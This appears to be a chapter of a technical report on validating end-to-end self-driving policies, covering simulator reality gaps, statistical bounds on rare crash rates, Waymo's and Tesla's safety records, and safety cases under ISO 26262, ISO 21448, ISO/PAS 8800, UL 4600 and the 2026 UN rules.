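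Many of the failures a search finds are useless. Another car may swerve into the tested car too late for any driver to avoid it, or a pedestrian may accelerate faster than a person can. The simulator may also record a crash that didn't happen, and *Model-Based Policy Adaptation* mentions a few such false collision signals. To sort the failures, an assessor can check the other road users' movements against recorded traffic and repeat the scene in a second simulator. A reference driver limited to the policy's sensor view can show whether the crash was avoidable.

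Unavoidable crashes should count in an estimate of total harm, but they don't help an engineer find out what the policy did wrong.

### Simulators built from recorded drives

CARLA's streets are computer graphics, but a policy for real cars trains mostly on real images, so newer simulators reconstruct real streets from recorded images. HUGSIM represents a scene with three-dimensional Gaussians, soft coloured blobs that a program adjusts until they reproduce the recorded images. The simulator can then draw the same street from positions the recording car never occupied.

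AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, also works from driving logs. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), it uses a ground surface and map to detect collisions and departures from the road, and a separate neural reconstruction to produce the camera images. At each step, the simulator moves the virtual cameras to the car's new position, renders the view from there and gives the images to the policy. The test is closed-loop because the camera view shifts if the car drifts.

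Training and test conditions still differ even when the images are realistic. Gao and colleagues ran several planners on 433 AlpaSim scenes. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route.

| Planner | Trained in AlpaSim | Scenes with a zero |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 349 |
| AutoVLA | No | 299 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 245 |
| DrivoR | No | 217 |
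| TransFuser model from the challenge organisers | Yes | 63 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 35 |

All four planners that hadn't trained in AlpaSim failed at least half of the scenes. Gao and colleagues conclude that these results reflect the simulator's unfamiliarity as much as the planners' quality. An assessor who saw only the 349 zeros could easily mistake unfamiliarity for poor planning. An assessor could also mistake familiarity with a simulator for good planning. Lao Siji, an adapted version of openpilot, beat the TransFuser model by 0.133 points out of 1 on AlpaSim, but the two were level on HUGSIM, where neither had trained.

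The other road users in these AlpaSim tests are a further weakness, because they repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the tested car. If the car stops correctly but sets off later than the human driver did, a replayed car can hit it from behind. Setting off early can also lead to collisions. In 31 of 35 front collisions for which Gao and colleagues knew the human's timing, Lao Siji was ahead of the human, by a median of two seconds. A crossing car that had cleared the junction before the human arrived might still be in the way, and the recording can't show whether its driver would have braked for the early car.

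Traffic models that react avoid this problem, but they need evidence that their simulated drivers behave like real ones. If simulated drivers always make room for a car that pushes in, a reckless policy will look safe. The assessor should compare the simulated drivers' gaps, braking and reaction times with those of real drivers in the area where the policy is intended to operate.

Rebuilt scenes are also short, because the recording covers only the streets the original car drove. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this prevents the long tests in which errors can accumulate. Generating the images instead may help. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces AlpaSim's reconstruction with a video model that produces the camera images as the car drives. Such a model could leave out a pedestrian or invent one, so its images need checking against the simulator's list of objects.

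### Simulated and real outcomes compared

A simulator causes false alarms if the policy fails only in simulation, and false confidence if the policy fails only in the real world. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured both with a small-scale car on indoor tracks and a digital copy of the car and tracks.

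The study tested an end-to-end policy trained on real camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with LiDAR. In addition to fully simulated and fully real tests, it included two mixed tests. In one, the real car drove with simulated sensor data. In the other, it drove with real sensor data to which virtual objects had been added. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| System and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added | Reality |
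|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation mispredicted the end-to-end policy's real-world performance on two of the three tracks, with one false alarm and one missed failure. The false alarm persisted when the real car drove on simulated images but disappeared with real images, so the simulated images caused it, not the simulated car's motion. The missed failure occurred in the unfamiliar room, where the simulator probably didn't reproduce the background that made the policy fail. The modular system's real-world failures came from its obstacle detection. When the researchers gave its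 planner the true obstacle positions, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard track. This fault didn't show up in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean.

The experiment was small. Five failures against none is hard to attribute to chance, but three against none is less convincing. It used one toy-sized car, one simulator and a simple policy, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for CARLA or AlpaSim. They do show that agreement on an easy track doesn't guarantee agreement on a harder one.

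Evidence from full-size cars is more encouraging but covers milder events. *Sim2Val* (2025) took junctions, bends and stops from road tests of an end-to-end policy and repeated them in simulation. Each run replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the policy drive for eight. Measures such as the car's position in its lane and its distance from the nearest road user correlated highly with the same measures on the road. This supports using the simulator to study ordinary driving, but it provides little evidence about emergency braking, which ordinary driving seldom requires.

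Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found direct or matched comparisons between simulation and reality in 132 of the 235 studies they reviewed. But many of these comparisons concern one component, such as a LiDAR model, and a realistic LiDAR signal doesn't show that a policy will pass or fail the same tests in simulation and on the road.

An assessor can check whether a particular policy's simulation results hold in the real world by repeating a sample of the simulated scenarios on a closed track with dummy pedestrians. The sample should include scenarios the policy passed as well as ones it failed. Repeating only the failures would reveal false alarms, but it would miss any hazard that the policy handles in simulation and not on the road.

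## Estimating the rate of rare crashes

Scenario and track tests show whether a policy can handle a given hazard. To support a claim such as "fewer than one injury collision per two million kilometres", an assessor must also estimate the collision rate, and the safer the policy, the fewer crashes there are to estimate it from.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a policy fails each test run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. Its chance of passing all $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. An assessor who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left is

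$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Similarly, after $d$ kilometres without a failure, the upper limit is about $3/d$ failures per kilometre.

A policy that passed all 220 Bench2Drive routes could still have a failure rate of 1.35% per route. The routes total 33 kilometres, so that rate is equivalent to about one failure every 11 kilometres. Ordinary roads are far less hazardous than these routes, so the policy would probably fail much less often there, but the benchmark score doesn't measure by how much.

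The limits for individual types of scenario are looser. *Bench2Drive* has five routes for each type, and a policy that passes all five could still fail 45% of the time in that type of scenario. If the five routes are so alike that a policy passes or fails them together, the benchmark has only 44 independent trials, and the overall limit rises from 1.35% to 6.6%. Running the same routes ten times doesn't help much. A policy that drives identically each time would collect 2,200 passes, but the repeats would add no evidence about other routes.

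The same bound applies to InterFuser's rate of zero pedestrian collisions per kilometre. Shao and colleagues used ten routes of one to two kilometres each, and the car completed 88.9% of the distance, so one pass covers roughly 9 to 18 kilometres. They report a spread for each result, which implies several passes, but don't state how many. After one pass without a pedestrian collision, the upper bound is one collision every 3 to 6 kilometres. After three such passes, it would be one every 9 to 18 kilometres, if repeated drives on the same routes counted as independent.

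To support the claim of fewer than one injury collision per two million kilometres, the developer needs about six million kilometres of driving without one. Even a policy whose true rate is half the permitted one has only a 22% chance of passing this test.

### The mileage needed for a comparison with human drivers

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. They treated each mile as a trial and solved for the number of failure-free miles:

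$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence level and $R$ is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

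The death rate for human drivers has risen since then, so the test has become easier to pass. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which lowers the required distance to about 250 million miles.

A fleet that has a fatal crash can still meet the standard, but it has to drive further. The table uses the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, and the original benchmark of 1.09.

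| Fatal events during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Measuring the rate precisely takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count. At the 2013 fatality rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles to observe.

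*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small counts, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism would matter for a fleet with two or three deaths. It doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above, and it barely affects the 8.8 billion, because the bell curve is a reasonable approximation for 96 events.

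A second objection is that deaths are not independent events, because one crash can kill several people. Driverless Future, a commentary site, counts fatal crashes instead and gets 291 million miles, only 6% more.

Both calculations leave out what an assessor already knows about the car before it drives. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list in December 2025, describes a version of the RAND problem that measures how much driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. In an invented example, earlier evidence makes an assessor 90% sure that a policy causes one death per 100 million miles, and leaves a 10% chance that it causes ten. About 8 million miles without a death would raise that confidence to 95%. If the worse possibility were 1.5 deaths instead of ten, the same increase would take about 150 million miles. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the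 driving needed, but the reduction depends on which alternatives that evidence has already excluded.

### Simulating dangerous situations more often

Direct simulation avoids the danger of road testing, but crashes are still rare. If a crash has a probability of one in a million per run, estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, and therefore about 100 million runs.

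Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and correcting for the change afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a situation $x$ on real roads and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation. The estimated crash probability after $N$ runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the weight. If pedestrians step out 1,000 times as often in the simulation as on the road, each crash with one of them counts as a thousandth of a crash.

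In the ideal case, the simulation produces the one-in-a-million crash in a tenth of its runs, and every crash has the same weight of 0.00001. The assessor then needs only about 900 runs for the same 10% error. About 90 of them end in a crash, so the estimated rate is 90 × 0.00001 / 900, which is the correct one in a million.

Real simulations fall short of this because nobody knows all the kinds of crash in advance. Suppose the one-in-a-million risk consists of two equally likely kinds of crash, and the simulation makes only the first more frequent. The second occurs in one of every ten million simulated runs. The assessor will almost certainly see none in 900 runs and will report half the true risk, with a small error margin. If the second kind occurs once, its weight of 5 raises the estimate to more than 5,000 times the true value. If it doesn't occur, the assessor can't tell from the 900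 runs that it exists, so assessors have to search broadly for failures before they estimate the rate.

A benchmark such as Bench2Drive also makes hazards more common than they are on the road, but it provides no weights to correct for this. An assessor could make the correction by multiplying the failure rate in each type of scenario by that type's exposure and adding the results, but five routes per type are too few. If a hazard occurs once every 1,000 kilometres and the policy passes all five routes, the upper limit of 45% on its failure rate still allows a failure every 2,200 kilometres from that hazard alone.

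### Speeding up tests by a factor of thousands

The best-known application to automated driving is *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). It trained the surrounding cars to create dangerous situations for the tested car.

A run of simulated driving contains many decisions by other drivers, and the run's weight is the product of their weights. Suppose an ordinary driver has a one-in-10,000 chance of cutting in at a particular moment, and the test raises it to one in ten. A cut-in then has a weight of 0.001, while a moment without one has a weight of 1.11. If the test does this at 100 moments and no car cuts in, the run's weight is about 37,000. A few such runs could dominate the estimate.

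Feng and colleagues therefore changed the other drivers' behaviour only at critical moments and let them follow a model of ordinary traffic the rest of the time. A learning algorithm struggled to find the right manoeuvres because most moments of driving contain no useful information about crashes. They removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so that much more of the data was informative.

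They then tested a real car among virtual vehicles on motorway and urban test tracks. The method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. At the upper end, 10,000 miles of such testing would be equivalent to a billion ordinary miles.

The result comes from a car running Autoware, an open-source modular system, rather than an end-to-end policy. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions as data, so the test could reveal poor reactions to a car cutting in but not a failure to detect it. An end-to-end policy needs camera images of every virtual vehicle, which makes each run slower and makes the result depend on how realistic the simulator is.

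O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues had already applied importance sampling to whole systems with learned perception and control in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (2018). On a simulated motorway, their method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. Feng and colleagues reported a much larger speedup, but the tests and baselines differed, and the possible speedup is larger for rarer crashes.

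*Sim2Val* compares an end-to-end policy's road tests with simulated repeats, which offers another way to reduce the required driving. If simulated and real results have a correlation of $\rho$, an assessor can use many simulations to correct the average of a few real drives. With unlimited simulation, the same precision requires only $1-\rho^2$ of the original real sample. A correlation of 0.9 would cut a million kilometres of real driving to 190,000. But the published correlations are for measures such as position in the lane. Establishing a correlation for crashes would require a set of real crashes, which the assessor doesn't have.

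### Assumptions behind the estimates

Every simulated crash rate depends on an estimate of exposure, which is how often the car encounters each situation. If close cut-ins are twice as common on the road as the traffic model assumes, the policy will have twice as many crashes from them as predicted. Exposure can also depend on the policy, because other drivers cut in more often when a car leaves large gaps. Exposure measured from human driving may therefore not apply to a learned policy.

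The simulator also has to reproduce the policy's real failures, and the small-car experiments in the previous section showed that it may not. Importance sampling estimates only the risk from situations in the model. Hazards that nobody has modelled add nothing to the estimate, however many simulations the assessor runs, so the total risk can only be higher.

Road testing avoids these three problems in the places where the cars drive, but the drives must be independent. A thousand cars running the same software can all misread the same new type of road sign on the same morning. The formula treats these failures as separate events, although they have one cause. The fleet's failure-free miles before the sign appeared provided much less evidence about that fault than their number suggested.

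The policy must also stay the same. If a fleet drives 50 million miles in three months, has no fatal crash, and then receives new software, the old version's record supports an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate. Combining the miles of successive versions justifies a tighter limit only if there is evidence that the updates didn't make driving more dangerous.

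According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman has pointed out that such assumptions are normally wrong. The post argues that the calculation is still useful for exposing excessive claims. If a developer has too few miles to support a claim even when every assumption holds, the claim is still unsupported when the assumptions are dropped.

### Hazards that occur only once

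Koopman also argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that test-driving a car and fixing the failures found may never make it safe enough if most of the danger comes from a very large number of very rare hazards.

Suppose one city has ten kinds of unusual hazard, each occurring once every 100,000 miles, and another has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles. A car in either city meets an unusual hazard once every 10,000 miles. After a million miles in the first city, a developer has seen each kind about ten times and can fix them all. After a million miles in the second, the developer has seen about 100 kinds once each, and fixing all of those removes 1% of the risk.

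One reply is that a policy doesn't have to encounter every hazard in training. A car that stops for any solid object in its lane can handle a sofa, a fallen tree or a loose horse without separate training for each. Tests like Fail2Drive check whether a given policy generalises this way, and TransFuser v6 did much worse on that test's unfamiliar hazards.

A developer can also use the Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be with a new kind of hazard. The estimate is the share of encounters so far whose kind has occurred exactly once. In the first city that share is close to zero after a million miles, and in the second it is about 99%. The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts hazards into kinds, so an assessor should set the categories beforehand.

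A crash rate measured on the road is still valid under Koopman's argument, because a fleet's record includes crashes from every cause, even if each cause occurs only once. But the argument weakens the case for applying that record to a new city or season, where the rare hazards may be different.

### Near misses and extreme-value methods

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so assessors would like to estimate crash rates from them. A simple method is to count the moments when the time to collision falls below a threshold and assume a fixed ratio, such as one crash for every 1,000 near misses.

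The ratio of near misses to crashes may differ from one driver to another. A policy that brakes late but reliably has many near misses and few crashes, while one that sometimes fails to detect an obstacle can have no near misses or crashes before it hits something at full speed. Ranking the two by near misses would put them in the wrong order.

Minor collisions are also hard to compare with human driving. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. People seldom report such contacts, so there is no reliable figure for human drivers.

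Supporters of near-miss measures can reply that they don't need a universal ratio between near misses and crashes. An engineer can compare two versions of the same policy, separately for each kind of encounter, and investigate any increase in near misses. This is a good use of the data, but it doesn't provide a crash rate.

Extreme-value methods try to do so by fitting a curve to the severity of near misses and extending it to the point of collision. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, used the short gaps between vehicles crossing each other's paths at signalled junctions to estimate how often they would collide. For encounters with a time to collision below a threshold $u$, one common curve gives

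$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{near miss}) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$ come from the data. The scale describes how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more severe, and the shape describes whether that decline speeds up or slows down near a collision. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-u/\sigma}$.

Suppose a policy has 200 encounters below one second in 100,000 kilometres, and the fitted scale is 0.15 seconds. The predicted crash rate depends enormously on the shape:

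| Shape $\xi$ | Predicted distance per crash |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 29 million km |
| 0 | 390,000 km |
| 0.1 | 83,000 km |

With 200 near misses, the 95% interval for a shape near zero runs from about −0.14 to 0.14, so the data are compatible with every row. At a shape of −0.15, just outside the interval, the curve gives crashes a probability of zero.

More data would narrow the range, and an assessor can check the method by using it to predict minor collisions, which are frequent enough to count. But the curve can only describe crashes that develop out of near misses. If a policy has a separate fault that makes it overlook white lorries, the resulting crashes follow no trend in the near-miss data. The method is therefore better suited to crashes caused by misjudged gaps than to those caused by undetected objects, which are a major concern with learned policies.

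### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest published driverless record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated ten years earlier. Waymo drove these miles while running a commercial service, so they were right that no developer could drive so far before release.

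Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are derived from its published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human rate treated as exact.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
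| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large, and they agree with earlier results. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

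The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Those 88 make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

Results for individual cities can look stronger than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes around Atlanta, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, and they would have none about 15% of the time. In Los Angeles they would average ten, so a count of zero is convincing.

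Waymo's record isn't enough to answer the question that Kalra and Paddock asked. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but doesn't report a separate rate for them, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three over the same distance.

The mileage also includes many software versions. Waymo says that separating the miles by version would reduce statistical power, and that recent miles make up most of the total. The overall record is good evidence that Waymo's development process has produced safe versions so far, but much weaker evidence about the safety of any single version.

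### The choice of human baseline

The narrow intervals account only for chance, and the choice of baseline can shift the results by more. Waymo's baseline uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes for human drivers would be about 700 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on national data, and reporting may differ between cities.

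The effect of location is larger. Waymo's injury-crash rates are fairly similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions are 90% and 65%. With the Los Angeles baseline, San Francisco's reduction would be 73%. An assessor should therefore look at the crash rate as well as the percentage reduction.

Mismatched units can also double or halve the result. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the rate of crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

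The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and people in old cars. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, or to compare its cars with taxis. The closest substitute is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

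Some of Waymo's cars were also empty between trips, with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that the reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

### Independent analysis and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies must report even trivial contacts to the government, so the researchers read the description of each crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), 22% of 736 public-road crashes met this standard, and 64 of them involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles.

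IIHS estimated that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reported. That is a 68% reduction, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% from the uncertainty in the count of 64 crashes alone. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement is reassuring, although IIHS also relied on mileage from Waymo and on crash reports that companies filed.

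Results varied more between cities. ConsumerAffairs reported reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small. The city with the best injury-crash result in Waymo's study therefore has one of the weakest results in the IIHS study. The two studies count different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo adjusts its baseline for neighbourhoods, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much a city's result depends on the method.

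IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This suggests that many of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes begin with another driver's mistake. The Waymo car's braking can still contribute to these crashes, so an assessor shouldn't exclude them.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. IIHS similarly concludes only that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". It couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't have to disclose their driverless mileage.

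In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner of the campaign group Families for Safe Streets calls the data limited and says they need more independent verification. His group wants automated cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and never worse in any operational design domain. By Waymo's figures, its rate of serious-injury crashes is about 19 times lower than the human rate, which meets the first condition, but its rate of all injury crashes is only 5.6 times lower. Meeting the second condition would require enough mileage in every domain to rule out a worse rate, and the Atlanta record shows how long that can take for serious injuries.

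### How far the fleet results apply to end-to-end policies

Waymo's safety record is for a complete service, which includes learned models, a separate layer that checks proposed paths, detailed maps, and staff who can give the car information remotely. Waymo's published comparison doesn't isolate any component's contribution, so it can't show how safe the learned models would be without the rest. It provides even less evidence about another company's end-to-end policy.

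Tesla, which describes its driving software as end-to-end, has a much shorter driverless record than Waymo. It claimed "zero notable incidents" over about 380,000 unsupervised miles. Even if "notable" included every injury crash, zero crashes over that distance would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 7.9 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's baseline for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 per million miles, so the record could not show that Tesla's cars were safer than human drivers.

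By the end of September 2026, Tesla's total was close to two million miles. At the Austin rate, human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over that distance. A complete crash record with no more than two would show a lower rate with 95% confidence, provided that the baseline suited Tesla's mostly low-speed routes and the software hadn't changed in ways that affect safety. To show with the same confidence that its rate of serious injuries was below the human rate of 0.17 per million miles, Tesla would need almost 18 million miles without a serious injury.

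## Assembling the safety case and seeking approval

These tests give an assessor a driving score, a list of failed scenarios, a proof about a LiDAR detector and an upper limit on a crash rate. A safety case organizes these different kinds of results. It begins with a claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians in this district". The evidence is something another person can check, such as the logs of 500 track runs with a dummy. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and developers can easily leave it unwritten.

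The 500 runs support the claim only if the network reacts to a dummy as it does to a person, the runs cover the distances and lighting found in the district, and the cars use the tested software. Each condition is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. Much of a reviewer's work is finding conditions that are missing from the safety case.

### A small safety case

Take the invented London claim again: fewer than one injury collision per two million kilometres for a policy that drives unsupervised, in daylight, on streets with limits up to 30 miles per hour. A minimal case for it might look like this:

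| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives only in its domain | Tests of the map boundary, the daylight check and the safe stop when either fails | Conditions that nobody listed, such as a flooded street |
| The policy handles the hazards found there | Scenario tests by outsiders, with a sample repeated on a track | Hazards missing from the scenarios |
| A separate controller stops the car if the policy misses an obstacle | A proof, plus measurements of the LiDAR and brakes | Low obstacles and steering errors |
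| Injury collisions are rare enough | Six million kilometres without one | Any later software version |
| The case stays valid after release | Monitoring, and rules for updates | Failures that the monitoring doesn't record |

A Bench2Drive score, whether 95 or 100, fills none of these rows. It belongs in the development record as a reason to spend money on the scenario tests.

The rows also have to be consistent with each other. In the earlier example of a separate LiDAR detector, the guarantee for half-metre-high obstacles held only up to about 43 kilometres per hour, but the claim allows 30 miles per hour (48 kilometres per hour). The proof is still correct but doesn't cover the claim's top speed, so the developer has to lower that speed to about 26 miles per hour or fit a better sensor.

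The safety case should also include contrary evidence. If the policy were TransFuser v6, the second row would have to include its collisions on 36% of Safe2Drive's work-zone routes. The developer could exclude work zones from the domain, but the first row would then need evidence that the car recognises a work zone early enough to stop before it. A network that overlooks traffic cones may also fail to recognise the work zone in time.

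The fourth row takes the most time. A hundred cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day need 300 days to cover six million kilometres, and nobody may change the software in the meantime. Before approval, these cars normally have safety drivers, who prevent some of the collisions the developer wants to count. Suppose there are no injury collisions in six million kilometres, but simulated replays suggest that 12 of the drivers' interventions each prevented one. The policy alone would then have had about one injury collision per 500,000 kilometres, four times the rate in the claim.

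### What the standards ask for

Four standards tell developers what to examine. None of them sets a crash rate that a car must achieve.

| Standard | Main question | Example of a problem it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if a part malfunctions? | The steering computer crashes |
| ISO 21448 | What can go wrong when every part works as designed? | The network takes a painted wall for open road |
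| ISO/PAS 8800 | Are the AI component and its data fit for the task? | The recordings contain few cyclists at dusk |
| UL 4600 | Is the safety case complete and sound? | Nobody considered a passenger opening a door in traffic |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, which is how easily the people involved can avoid the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing. Without a driver, nobody in the car can correct a wrong turn, which moves many hazards closer to D. Engineers then derive requirements for every part and link each requirement to a test.

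That method suits a brake controller, but an end-to-end policy has no complete specification. Developers can state goals for the whole car, such as not hitting pedestrians, but nobody can list every way a pedestrian might look or derive the network's weights from such a list. The share of code that tests execute, a common measure of test quality, also stops being useful, because processing a single camera frame runs nearly all of the network's code.

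ISO 21448 fits better because it is concerned with how the system behaves. Under the standard, the developer classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Testing should reveal unknown hazards, which the developer then removes or reduces. The developer must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching an assistance system. But the search for unknown hazards has no clear stopping point, especially if most of the risk comes from a large number of rare hazards.

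ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both ISO standards to AI components. It calls for safety requirements on the data as well as on the network, and for records of how developers collected, labelled and checked the data. These requirements matter because the recordings largely serve as the policy's specification. When the expert PDM-Lite slowed for pedestrians whom the policy's cameras couldn't see, policies learned to brake badly even though the network's code had no defect. A data requirement could have prevented this by specifying that whenever the expert slows down, the policy's sensors must register the reason. However, developers must first identify such requirements, and researchers found this one by studying failures.

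UL 4600 applies to the safety case for a vehicle without a human driver. It lists many topics that the developer must either address or justify omitting. The developer must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For example, if the case relies on the controller intervening needlessly at most once per 1,000 kilometres, the developer has to measure that rate on the road and revise the case if the rate is higher.

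Retraining complicates the safety case under all four standards. The proof about the LiDAR detector still holds if the detector and brakes are unchanged, but the scenario results and road kilometres apply to the old network. Developers can let a new version compute plans in the background while the old one drives, but this open-loop test can't show how errors compound.

If the developer released a new network every month, the hundred London cars would drive about 600,000 kilometres on each version, a tenth of the distance needed to support the claim. The developer would then have to base part of its argument on its release process, by showing that its tests catch dangerous versions. An assessor can check this by submitting a version with a deliberate fault without telling the people who run the tests.

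### The global rules of June 2026

The new United Nations rules rely heavily on arguments about process. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. In March, Japan's representative had told the forum that the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the regulation has no single performance threshold.

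*New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, lists manufacturers' main duties. They need an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life. Their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria, and they must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, they must monitor and report its performance, and each car must store safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the proposal called for a comprehensive safety case, with validation in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The credibility criteria matter for end-to-end policies, whose failures can depend on small differences between simulated and real images.

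The regulation also requires driving at least as good as that of a competent human driver. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, and an assessor can't apply it directly to fleet data without a crash rate for competent drivers. It is easier to apply to individual scenarios. An older UN rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, includes a model of a driver who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger and brakes at up to 0.774 g. If that driver would have avoided a crash, the automated car should have avoided it too. Such a model is much less useful for judging whether a car should slow in advance for a child who might be behind a van.

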